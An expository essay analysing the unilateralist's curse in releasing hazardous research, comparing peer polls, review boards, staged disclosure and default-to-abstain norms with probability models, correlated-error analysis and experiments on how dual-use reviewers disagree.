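# Which procedures reduce unilateralist errors when hazardous research is released

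## The problem and the four proposed remedies

When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, it tends to happen too often, because the person with the most optimistic estimate of its value determines whether it happens. This tendency is called the unilateralist's curse. It applies to the release of hazardous research, such as a method for making a virus more dangerous, a flaw in widely used software, or an AI model that nobody can recall once it is out, because many people may be able to publish the research and only one has to do so.

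Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) introduce the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with an invented case. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but it might also help somebody build a devastating weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The details soon become common knowledge.

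The scientists are all unselfish and want the same thing, but the dissenter estimates the value of publishing differently from his colleagues. Any scientist who favours publication can decide the matter for the whole group by publishing, because those who favour silence can only keep silent themselves.

### Why the most optimistic judge decides

Suppose a result would do more harm than good, and each person who could release it estimates its value separately. Some guess too high and others too low, with no overall bias, so the average may be very accurate. But someone will release the result if the highest guess is positive, and that guess is likely to be further above the truth when more people are guessing. This is selection bias, because the person who acts is the one with the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues call it the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century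 result that a group of fairly reliable, independent judges becomes more accurate as it grows. The theorem concerns the group's middle opinion, which improves as people are added even though the highest estimate gets worse.

Economists know the pattern from auctions as the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) credits its discovery to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote about it in 1971. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their hypothesis that a company's estimates may be right on average across all the tracts it bids for and still be too high for the tracts it wins. Thaler suggests demonstrating this in a classroom by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid will very probably fall well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid will exceed it, so a group that is cautious on average can still have a winner who overpays.

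*The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) explains the winner's curse with diamond dealers bidding for a rough stone. The winner learns that every other dealer thought the stone was worth less. Robert Wilson, who shared that year's economics prize with Paul Milgrom, showed that bidders respond by offering less than their best estimate, and even less when they are more uncertain. Milgrom showed that the auction format also matters. In an English auction, the price rises openly and bidders learn about their rivals' estimates by watching them drop out. They get no such information before bidding in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone accepts it. Releasing hazardous research is more like a Dutch auction, because the first person to release it ends the process and colleagues who have quietly decided against release are hard to see.

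The comparison fails because different people bear the loss. A dealer who overbids loses his own money, which gives him a good reason to correct for the winner's curse next time. When a scientist wrongly publishes a weapon recipe, the harm falls on everyone else, and the scientist may never learn of it.

### Two faults, and two ways to be wrong

Handing the decision to a typical judge would remove selection bias but not correlated errors, the mistakes that judges share because they have the same training, information, interests or advisers. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier working paper, distinguishes the two problems. If everyone is too optimistic, even a lone judge will release things that should stay secret, and the curse is not the cause. A commenter on a forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, gives the example of a population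 in which 90% take their opinion on a topic from one guru. A headcount finds an overwhelming majority, but it reflects only one person's judgment.

The best recent measurements of this effect come from panels of AI language models, which researchers can question thousands of times. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges supplied about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that going beyond five judges brought almost no benefit, and that the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) gives a mathematical reason: when judges share errors, a majority vote keeps some minimum error rate however many judges join. These numbers can't be assumed to apply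 to virologists, but the same mechanism can affect human panels. Correlated errors don't always make majority voting worse, however. The 2013 working paper cites a result by Krishna Ladha that it can tolerate some correlation without getting worse.

Correlated errors also reduce selection bias, which makes cases harder to interpret. If all the judges think alike, the highest estimate is barely above the typical one, so selection bias nearly disappears but the shared mistake remains. In Li and Hai's model, a panel of fixed size whose errors coincide almost completely behaves like one judge under any voting rule, whether a single yes is enough or everyone must agree. A laboratory whose members all approve of publishing may therefore have no optimistic outlier and still be wrong.

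A decision about release can go wrong in two ways. Wrongful release is releasing a result whose true net value is negative, and wrongful withholding is holding back one whose true net value is positive. Rules that prevent more of one error usually cause more of the other. Li and Hai credit the economists Sah and Stiglitz with formalizing this trade-off, in which requiring unanimity blocks more bad proposals but also more good ones, while permissive rules let more of both through.

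A likely case of wrongful withholding began in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They published without the genetic sequence to keep the toxin from bad actors, but this also limited the number of groups who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest that the secrecy may have increased the risk it was supposed to reduce.

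The opposite error occurs when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic estimate then decides and good things happen too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. It is a serious worry for anyone designing safeguards. If a paper needs approval from a laboratory head, a university, a funder and a journal, the most pessimistic of the four decides. The two errors aren't quite equally harmful, since a withheld result can still be published later and a published one can't be taken back, but the botulinum case shows that waiting can also do harm.

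### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a general rule called the principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone acting for the common good who could take or block an action alone should do so less often, by just enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone followed the rule. This doesn't require always agreeing with the majority, and there are three models for applying the principle.

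One remedy is collective deliberation, in which the people involved share their data and reasoning to try to resolve their disagreement. People often still disagree after seeing all the information, and they may not know who else is involved. With hazardous research, sharing the information may itself be the act in dispute.

Another remedy is to adjust one's own estimate, as Wilson's bidders do. A scientist who is inclined to publish asks what the result would be worth if his estimate were the highest of all. He doesn't need to communicate with the others, but he does need some idea of how many could act, and few people can do the arithmetic. The forum essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* describes another problem. A scientist notices that nobody else has published, concludes that they must all think it a bad idea, and decides to keep quiet. But if the others reasoned in the same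 way, they would have kept quiet whatever they believed, so he learns nothing from their silence and has no more reason to keep quiet than before. In the essay's model, the solution is for each scientist to publish only with some probability, but a majority vote still does far better.

Under the remaining model, people keep their own beliefs but defer in their actions: "comply in action, defy in thought." Bostrom and colleagues note that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would remove the selection bias, since height has nothing to do with optimism. But the rule would not protect against the tallest person's own mistakes, and nobody would accept it. Their more serious suggestions are to obey existing institutions that prevent unilateral action, to hold a majority vote, or, where no vote is possible, to act only if one judges that a majority would approve.

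### The four remedies

**A peer poll** means asking others who could release the result, or who can judge it, for separate opinions and following the majority or the average. It is mainly a way of deferring in action, but if the person asking treats the answers only as evidence, it becomes a way of adjusting an estimate. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes something close to a peer poll. Before publishing on CRISPR-based gene drive, a technique for spreading engineered changes through wild populations, he and his colleagues consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that it would be difficult to misuse. He explains that such consultation is rare because scientists who reveal their plans risk a rival publishing first.

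Deciding who gets a vote is difficult. A poll of only the people able to release a result is biased towards enthusiasts, because it leaves out anyone who thought the work unwise and never acquired the ability. Including outsiders would mean telling them the secret. As a partial solution, the 2013 paper suggests that insiders imagine how informed outsiders would vote, but this reintroduces the insiders' own biases.

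**A review board** is a standing or appointed group with authority to approve, change, delay or refuse a piece of research or its release. Researchers who follow its decisions are also deferring in action, but to an institution rather than a vote. In 2003, after one paper described a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice and another described building poliovirus from chemicals, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen for papers open to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. A board has authority only within its own country. If each country has its own board, the country with the most favourable view of the work is most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse recurs between countries.

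**Staged disclosure** means releasing a result in steps, by content, recipient or time, with a chance to stop between steps. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three models because it leaves open who decides, but it limits how much any single decision can reveal. It most resembles deliberation, since the people who receive an early version can report what they find before the next step. Lewis and colleagues favour looking for such intermediate options, including checks on who gains access, and judge a method by how much more it helps the well-intentioned than the malicious.

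**A default-to-abstain norm** is a rule that nobody proceeds unless a stated condition is met, such as wide agreement or a safety showing. It has roughly the same effect as adjusting one's estimate, since everybody needs a stronger case before acting, but it requires no calculation. If the condition is other people's agreement, it also involves deference. American microbiologists adopted such a norm in 1974, when they paused work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. Of the four remedies, this one is the most prone to the reverse of the curse, because one pessimist can stop everything if the condition is unanimous agreement.

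### Where the curse matters

Some critics think society has already mostly dealt with the problem this caution is meant to solve. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it applies. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch dangers. He sees three areas where such protection is missing. The first is tail risks, meaning small chances of extreme harm, which occur too rarely for institutions to have adapted to them. The second is under-regulated areas, where nobody checks for dangers, as when companies put lead in petrol in the 1920s. The third is new technologies, which tend to arrive before there are rules to govern them.

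Hazardous research often falls into more than one of these. Armstrong's example is gain-of-function research on influenza, which gives a virus new or stronger properties. Some of the review in that case came from "researchers with closely aligned priorities." An institution can therefore exist and still supply little independent judgment, which is again the problem of correlated errors.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further than Armstrong. It points out that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and that much progress has come from people who ignored these pressures. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Their own example of Daniel Ellsberg is awkward for them, because he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that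 successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that modern science, which awards prizes for being first, may discourage unilateral action much less than older societies did.

The essay also holds that in fields such as weapons technology the harms are widely understood and altruists acting alone play a minor role. That seems hasty, given that in 1979 the staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy harmed the public.

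### What to ask of a real case

Real releases don't come with a known true value attached, so a case can support a remedy only if several facts about it are clear:

1. Who could have released the result? If only one laboratory had it, the curse hardly applies.
2. Who made the decision, and who chose them? A scientist who picks his own advisers may pick agreeable ones.
3. Were their judgments independent? Ten signatures from one field may amount to two or three opinions.
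4. What happened afterwards, both in harm and in useful work lost or delayed?
5. What can anyone infer without knowing how the alternative would have gone?

The last is usually the main difficulty. Bostrom and colleagues say it may still be too soon to judge the hydrogen bomb article, decades after it appeared. The mousepox paper is just as hard to judge. Its critics said it showed how to make smallpox, a related virus, resistant to vaccination. Its defenders said it exposed the danger of relying on vaccines alone and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Both effects could be real, and the absence of an attack since then doesn't show which was larger.

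## What each remedy achieves in a simple model

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model of the unilateralist's curse. A result has a true value, V*, which is positive if releasing it would do more good than harm and negative if the reverse is true. Each of N people could release it. None of them knows V*, so each makes an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, so overestimates are as likely as underestimates. Everyone wants the best outcome and releases the result if their own estimate is above zero.

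Suppose that five people could release a result, that the true value V* of releasing it is −1, and that the errors in their estimates of V* have a standard deviation of 1. Each person will wrongly judge release to be good only if their error is above +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. All five avoid that mistake in 42.2% of cases (0.841^5), and somebody releases the result in the other 57.8%. In general, if each of N people has a chance p of making the mistake, the chance of a wrongful release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

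The risk climbs quickly with the number of people: 49.9% for four, 82% for ten and 97% for twenty. (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% at four, but it falls just short.) The risk also depends on how bad the result is. With five people, a result worth −0.1 gets out 95% of the time and a result worth −2 only 11% of the time, so the curse mostly concerns results that are mildly bad compared with the uncertainty about them. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the risk. If estimates of a new pathogen's danger are twice as scattered, the −1 result gets out 84% of the time instead of 58%, and estimates for technologies that nobody has used yet are probably very scattered.

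### One judge, a majority or an average

The simplest remedy is to let one fixed person, such as the tallest, decide for all five. The rate of wrongful release then falls from 58% to 16%, which is that person's own error rate. A review board that in practice consists of one official achieves only this reduction.

A majority vote is less likely than a single judge to release a bad result or withhold a good one. The bad result gets out only if at least three of the five make the same mistake, which has a 3.1% chance. The model is symmetrical, so if V* is +1 instead of −1, the majority wrongly withholds the result 3.1% of the time as well.

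Averaging the five estimates works better than a majority vote and errs only 1.3% of the time. The average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, so it must be too high by more than two standard deviations before a −1 result looks good. Averaging uses the size of each estimate, while a vote uses only whether it is positive or negative. This suggests that someone running a peer poll should ask for numbers and not just a yes or a no. However, one extreme estimate can shift the average by any amount, whereas a majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate. People are also not very good at rating the value of a virology paper on a numerical scale.

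Condorcet's jury theorem explains why larger groups do better. If all judges are right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows (using odd numbers to avoid ties). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges to repeated tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. In the example, where each judge is right 84% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 97% of the time, and the majority in a group of 25 is wrong about three times in 100,000.

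These figures hold only if everyone obeys the vote. If one of the five votes but will release the result anyway when his own estimate is positive, the chance of wrongful release rises from 3% to 17%, slightly worse than with a single judge. With two such people it is 29%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project and one intends to go ahead whatever the outcome of the vote. They think there is a case for denying that nation a vote, partly for fairness and partly as an incentive to comply. But the nation could still act without a vote, and the figures above suggest that a vote does little to restrain someone who won't accept its result.

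### When everyone must agree

If release requires all five people to approve, the −1 result gets out about once in 10,000 times. But when the result is good (V* = +1), each person still has a 15.9% chance of misjudging it. One misjudgment is enough to block release, so the group wrongly withholds the result 57.8% of the time. This figure is the same as in the original curse because the problem is the same with the sign reversed.

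Individual vetoes have the same effect when they are spread across separate bodies. If a good paper needs one person's approval at each of four bodies, it is blocked about half the time. In practice a veto is often weaker, because the author can find another funder or journal, which creates a different problem.

Whether to require unanimity depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose good results (+1) and bad ones (−1) are equally common. Requiring four approvals out of five instead of three cuts wrongful release from 3.1% to 0.3% but raises wrongful withholding from 3.1% to 18%. The stricter rule is better only if a wrongful release does more than about five times the damage of a wrongful withholding. Going from four approvals to five is better only if it does about 150 times the damage. A ratio of 150 seems implausible for a flaw in a web browser but may be too low for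 a method of making a pandemic virus. No single voting rule is therefore right for all hazardous research, and a default-to-abstain norm with a demanding condition makes more sense the closer the worst case is to a catastrophe. Li and Hai prove more generally that a committee's best threshold never becomes more lenient as wrongful acceptance becomes more harmful.

### Being cautious alone

People who can't hold a vote can still each require a higher estimate of a result's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher, under the added assumption that the values of results follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the same spread as the errors. A lone decision-maker should then act on any estimate above zero. If two people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold is about 1. The same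 calculation for five gives about 1.13.

When all five people in the example use this threshold, they wrongly release the −1 result 8% of the time, down from 58%, and wrongly withhold the +1 result 5% of the time. They can do this without communicating with each other. The threshold is the model's closest equivalent to a default-to-abstain norm.

The threshold does little unless everyone uses it. If one person adopts it and the other four go on trusting their own estimates, wrongful release falls only from 58% to 51%, because most of the risk came from those four.

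Rational people might not need a norm. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, developed the relevant reasoning for juries. A juror's vote matters only when it changes the verdict, so a strategic juror assumes that it will and considers what the other jurors must have thought in that case. A scientist who wonders what his colleagues' silence means reasons the same way.

Suppose 15 scientists are each right 75% of the time about whether a result is good, and good and bad results are equally common. One of them has a favourable impression. If the other 14 would each publish on a favourable impression but none does, all 14 must have unfavourable impressions. The odds that the result is bad are then about 1.6 million to one, so the first scientist should not publish. A group of rational people therefore can't all follow the policy of acting on their own impressions, because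 each of them would do better to abandon it.

Always staying silent isn't self-consistent either, because scientists could then learn nothing from each other's silence. Under the random policy that is self-consistent, a scientist with an unfavourable impression never publishes, and one with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. At that rate, a favourable impression combined with everyone else's silence leaves the odds exactly even.

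This weakens the curse. A bad result is published 43% of the time, compared with almost 99% if all 15 scientists act on their impressions alone. But a good result now stays unpublished 18% of the time, which makes the average error rate about 30%. One scientist deciding for everybody would be wrong only 25% of the time. Adding more rational scientists doesn't help either, since the two error rates settle at about 42% and 19%. A majority vote among the same 15 people is wrong 1.7% of the time. The vote is much more accurate because it uses all 15 impressions, while scientists who act alone learn from the others only whether somebody has already published. The rational-agent argument correctly answers the claim that unselfish people must fall victim to the curse, but as practical advice it mostly supports holding the vote.

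Strategic reasoning also damages the unanimity rule. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, requiring a unanimous verdict can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can even rise with the size of the jury. The same can happen on a review board if a reviewer with doubts reasons that her objection matters only when everyone else approves, in which case she is probably mistaken, so she approves too. If all 15 people in the example must agree and they reason this way, a bad result passes about 18% of the time, compared with about once in a billion if they simply report their impressions. The very low figures for unanimity therefore depend on reviewers reporting their doubts.

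### When the judges share their mistakes

Every figure so far assumes independent errors, and the 2016 paper does not analyze correlated ones. One way to model correlation is to split each person's error into a part that everyone shares and a private part. If the two parts have equal variance, the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5. This leaves each person's accuracy unchanged but greatly changes how the group behaves.

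| Rule for release (five people) | Wrongful release at V* = −1, independent errors | Wrongful release, correlation 0.5 | Wrongful withholding at V* = +1, independent errors | Wrongful withholding, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 41% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| One fixed person decides | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 10.6% | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| Average of the estimates | 1.3% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.8% |
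| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 1.5% | 58% | 41% |
| Private threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 21% |

When colleagues think alike, the curse is milder, but the remedies get worse by a larger factor. Averaging cuts wrongful release to about a quarter of its original rate, compared with about a fortieth when colleagues judge independently. A private threshold set on the assumption of independent judgment is too cautious, and good results stay secret four times as often.

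The average of n independent estimates has 1/n times the variance of one estimate. If every pair of errors has correlation r, that factor becomes (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The panel is therefore equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, which is its effective number. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. Even an unlimited panel with a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to only two independent judges, and its average still leads to an error 7.9% of the time, which is the probability that the shared part of the error alone is above +1. Li and Hai's formula for very large majority votes gives the same figure.

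Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already proved in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper limits "remarkably low." The formula also explains why panels of AI judges perform poorly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones and any number of them worth at most 2.6. *RoPoLL* (2026) found correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of 13 AI judges, which limits a panel's worth to two independent judges or fewer. Hossain and colleagues found the lowest correlation, about 0.2 for a panel of ten, but even there 16 judges were worth only 4.7. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for AI judges but only an illustration for people who review dangerous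 research, although experiments have measured how much such reviewers disagree.

In a peer poll, whom a scientist asks matters more than how many people he asks. If he averages his estimate with that of one equally accurate outsider whose errors are independent of his, he will err 7.9% of the time. He would err just as often if he consulted an unlimited number of colleagues whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with his and with each other's.

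Keeping the judges apart is not enough to make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that secret ballots produce independent votes, because people who never confer may still have read the same evidence and learned the same methods. It also describes a jury theorem that allows for this. Under the theorem's assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the probability that the shared evidence points the right way. If every reviewer relies on the same misleading animal study, a larger board will reach the wrong conclusion by a larger margin.

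Intuition is most misleading about unanimous approval, which is much weaker evidence when judges' errors are correlated. If five independent judges all approve, the evidence favours a +1 result over a −1 result by about 4,200 to one, but with a correlation of 0.5 it is only 39 to one. At that correlation, unanimous approval does not justify release if good and bad results are equally common and a wrongful release would be 100 times as harmful as a wrongful withholding. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5 this happened about once in 66. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found the same pattern in a real panel of nine models.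 When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Correlated errors make unanimous approval less reassuring, but they also strengthen the case for requiring it. With independent errors, requiring the fifth approval was worthwhile only if wrongful release was at least about 150 times as harmful as wrongful withholding. With a correlation of 0.5, that threshold falls to about six times, because four approvals from people who think alike are weak evidence. Li and Hai add that if judges' errors coincide more on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a warning sign. This could plausibly happen in a research field whose members disagree about other matters but have all overlooked the same danger.

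### Trying one board after another

If a proposer can take a refusal to another review board, the unilateralist's curse returns, because approval by any one board is enough. Suppose a board of five decides by majority vote and wrongly approves the −1 result 3.1% of the time. If the proposer can try up to five boards, each with new members, the chance that at least one wrongly approves is 1 − 0.969^5, or 14.6%. A sixth board raises it above 17%, which is higher than the chance that a single judge would wrongly approve the result.

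Applying to several boards still raises the risk of wrongful approval when people's errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 among all 25 people, each extra board adds less risk, because it tends to repeat the first board's judgment. But the first board already wrongly approves 10.6% of the time, and five attempts raise that to 23%.

A proposer who can choose a favorable board may not need several attempts. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) describes Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's economic model of "forum shopping", in which firms choose a certifier for their product from agencies that range from fully independent to fully aligned with the firm. In the running example, a single board whose members all overrate results by half a standard deviation wrongly approves the −1 result 17% of the time, which is more often than a proposer would get it approved by trying five neutral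 boards in turn.

In hazardous research, an author whose paper is rejected by one journal can send it to another, as happened with a paper on making horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Medical research offers a better-documented attempt to deal with this problem. Institutional review boards approve studies on human subjects, and in 1998 US government inspectors reported "a few situations" in which researchers unhappy with one board had switched to another without telling it about the first. The US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) asked for comments on whether to require disclosure of earlier reviews.

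The notice sets out a dilemma about what to disclose. An earlier board might have had a member who knew of animal studies showing a greater risk than the researchers admitted, and a second board would want to know that. But a second board that knew of the earlier decision might also copy a prestigious board's mistake. In the model, disclosure replaces the problem of repeated attempts with that of correlated errors. Adding up the votes would keep the benefit of both boards. If the proposer's five boards formed a single electorate of 25 people with independent errors, they would approve the bad result about 0.003% of the time, compared with 14.6% when any board's approval is enough.

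The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) dropped the idea of a rule on board shopping. Most of the 55 comments came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice and did not think it a significant problem, and many worried about extra work and delay. The agency concluded that board shopping either did not occur or was too minor to justify a rule. The comments are weak evidence for that conclusion because the complaint was that the second board doesn't know about the first. Board members would therefore have little first-hand knowledge of the practice whether it was rare or common.

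Second attempts are not always harmful. If each board has five members and must be unanimous, a proposer with a good result fails 58% of the time at the first board, but only 6.5% of the time if they can try five independent boards. The chance of wrongful release across all five boards is still only about one in 2,000. A right of appeal can therefore work well with strict boards but not with lenient ones, and someone has to keep track of how many appeals there have been.

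### Releasing in steps

Voting and averaging make better use of the opinions people already have, whereas staged disclosure tries to obtain new information before the last irreversible step. The OECD uses the economic term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more in the meantime.

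How much a first stage helps depends on how much independent information it produces. In the example, a person deciding alone wrongly releases the −1 result 16% of the time. If a first stage gives her one more independent estimate, as accurate as her own, and she averages the two, her error rate falls to 7.9%. If it gives her four such estimates, the rate falls to 1.3%, the same as from averaging five judges' estimates.

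However, the first stage may itself do harm. Let s be the share of the total harm that it causes, and let t be the chance that the harm becomes visible in time for someone to stop the rest. Staging then avoids (1 − s) × t of the expected harm from releasing everything at once. If the first stage does a fifth of the harm and there is an even chance of noticing it in time, staging avoids 40%. Staging also delays good results. If good and bad results are equally common and equally large, staging is worthwhile in this example as long as the delay removes less than 40% of a good result's value.

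By the same formula, staging gains nothing if s is 1 or t is 0. If s is 1, the first stage has already given away the dangerous part. This can happen even when researchers withhold the details, because for some discoveries the news that something is possible is most of what a competent imitator needs. If t is 0, nobody can see the harm before the next stage. For example, a weapon built in secret from a published method leaves no trace until someone uses it, so a year without visible harm after the first stage is very weak evidence that the second is safe.

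Waiting and partial release are also different ways to learn. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who introduced the concept, assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. If that is true of a hazardous result, for instance because other researchers are already working on a vaccine, then postponing release provides the same information without the harm of releasing a part. Partial release is justified only when people learn something from the release itself, as when outsiders have to handle a system before anyone can find its faults.

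Early recipients also add risk because they may be able to release the result themselves. If the five people in the example share it in full with five others who can all publish it, the number of potential unilateralists rises to ten and the chance of wrongful release from 58% to 82%. Recipients who can test the result but can't pass it on add information without adding potential unilateralists. Most of the benefit of the first stage therefore depends on access controls and on who has the authority to stop the next stage.

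## Experiments on how reviewers judge the same hazard

Researchers can assume in a model how much judges' estimates vary, but for real hazards they have to measure it. One way is to give several reviewers the same project and compare their conclusions.

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, compared how different people judged the same dual-use research, which has legitimate aims but produces results that people could also use to cause serious harm. In 2021 they recruited 18 experienced reviewers of such research and 49 synthetic biology students to assess projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which teams, mostly of undergraduates, engineer living organisms. Each participant could assess up to four projects, and each project received assessments from 8 to 11 experts and 27 to 30 students.

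The reviewers read an anonymized packet of four to eight pages on each project. They answered questions, adapted from a US government guide, about how likely misuse was and how bad it would be. Finally, they rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and said which of eight measures they would recommend, ranging from extra training to stopping the project.

| Project | Intended benefit | Possible misuse | Experts who endorsed stopping it |
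|---|---|---|---|
| Insects that carry protective viruses to crops | Prevents bacterial infections | Spreading harmful viruses in the same way | 2 of 8 |
| Proteins with artificial building blocks | Allows new protein designs | New toxins, or DNA orders that evade screening | None |
| A fungus that evades cockroaches' immune systems | Controls a pest | Making other pathogens more dangerous | None |
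| Bacteria that produce psilocybin, a psychedelic drug | Makes psychiatric research cheaper | Illegal drug production and theft | 1 of 8 |

For two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible scores. They disagreed even more about how much current synthetic biology research could count as dual-use research of concern (the official US term for the most worrying dual-use research), with estimates from 3% to 100%.

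The experts also disagreed about what to do. Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the eight measures. This is close to the 58% expected by chance, given that experts endorsed an average of 2.4 measures per project, or about 30%. Agreement was 81% on whether to modify or stop a project, mainly because experts rarely wanted either, and 53% on the other six measures.

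Greene and colleagues expected the experts' ratings to vary less than the students', but found no evidence that they did. The experts rated the risk lower on average (2.3 against 2.9), mostly because of the psilocybin project, which they rated 1.8 and the students rated 3.5. The two groups may have disagreed about whether making illegal drugs counts as dual use at all. If so, they were answering different questions, and averaging their scores would not give a better answer to either question.

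Reviewers who were more excited about a project did not rate it as significantly less risky. This makes polling enthusiasts slightly less worrying, but these reviewers had no stake in the projects, and a sample this small could miss a moderate effect. The students also rated each project before and after working through the government's questions, and their average rating hardly changed. A checklist may help reviewers explain their conclusions better without changing them.

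### What a board of five would decide

US policy requires institutions to review dual-use research in groups of at least five, but the outcome depends heavily on who is on the board and how it votes. Greene and colleagues calculated how often five randomly chosen experts would include nobody who favoured stopping a project. The figure is 24% for the crop insects, or (1 − 2/8)^5, and 51% for psilocybin. By the same reasoning, a board would stop the insect project 76% of the time if any member could veto it, but 10% of the time if it decided by majority vote.

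These percentages are rough because they come from eight people. If two of eight experts endorse stopping a project, the true share among all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. The study also counted "seriously consider" as an endorsement, so the two experts may not have been certain that the team should stop.

The disagreement doesn't show who was right. Six of the eight experts thought the insect project was safe enough to continue. If they were right, a majority vote among similar experts would usually reach the correct decision. But if the team should have stopped, a board of five such experts would still vote to continue about 90% of the time. Polling more experts would make that mistake more likely.

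Agreement among reviewers is just as hard to interpret. No expert endorsed stopping the cockroach fungus project, which had the lowest average risk rating of the four (1.6 among experts). But the original team had not addressed dual use, and iGEM regards the project as a near miss. The competition added policies on gain-of-function projects the following year. The organizers may have overreacted, or the reviewers may all have missed what worried them.

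The spread of reviewers' opinions reflects only the errors they don't share. If the reviewers are estimating the same thing, a wide spread means that averaging their answers can cancel out some individual errors. But they may instead differ in how much risk they are willing to accept, and averaging those preferences produces a compromise rather than a more accurate estimate.

Greene and colleagues suggest dealing with these two kinds of disagreement separately. To improve estimates of risk, they would give reviewers background facts, such as how often similar projects succeed and how many people have the skills to misuse them. Reviewers would also have to write down what harm they fear and how it would happen. To settle how much risk is acceptable, regulators could copy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a strict limit that almost everyone would accept and requires whatever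 precautions are needed to meet it. But Greene and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate misuse is much harder to model than a reactor accident.

Another suggestion is to make precautions less burdensome, which may be the most practical idea for a divided board. People who think the risk is tiny and people who think it is large can both accept a precaution that takes almost no money or effort.

Reviewers on real boards probably disagree less than those in the study, because Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects and their reviewers could neither question the scientists nor talk to each other. The researchers expect discussion to narrow the differences, although the US biosecurity board still split in its 2012 vote on bird flu research. Narrower differences are not necessarily an improvement. The researchers cite anecdotal reports that institutions' boards approve nearly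 everything, which fits the known tendency of groups that already lean one way to become more certain through discussion.

### Voting alone or talking first

In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) tested whether discussion makes a group more accurate. In 2019 they asked 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh to judge whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. The students voted in groups of five, whose membership changed every round, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. In some sessions they voted without communicating, and in others they could first exchange text messages for up to three minutes.

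Burdea and Woon classified a statement as "easy" if more than 60% of students were right about it beforehand, and "hard" if fewer than 40% were.

| Statements | Individual votes, no discussion | Group decisions, no discussion | Individual votes after discussion | Group decisions after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% correct | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

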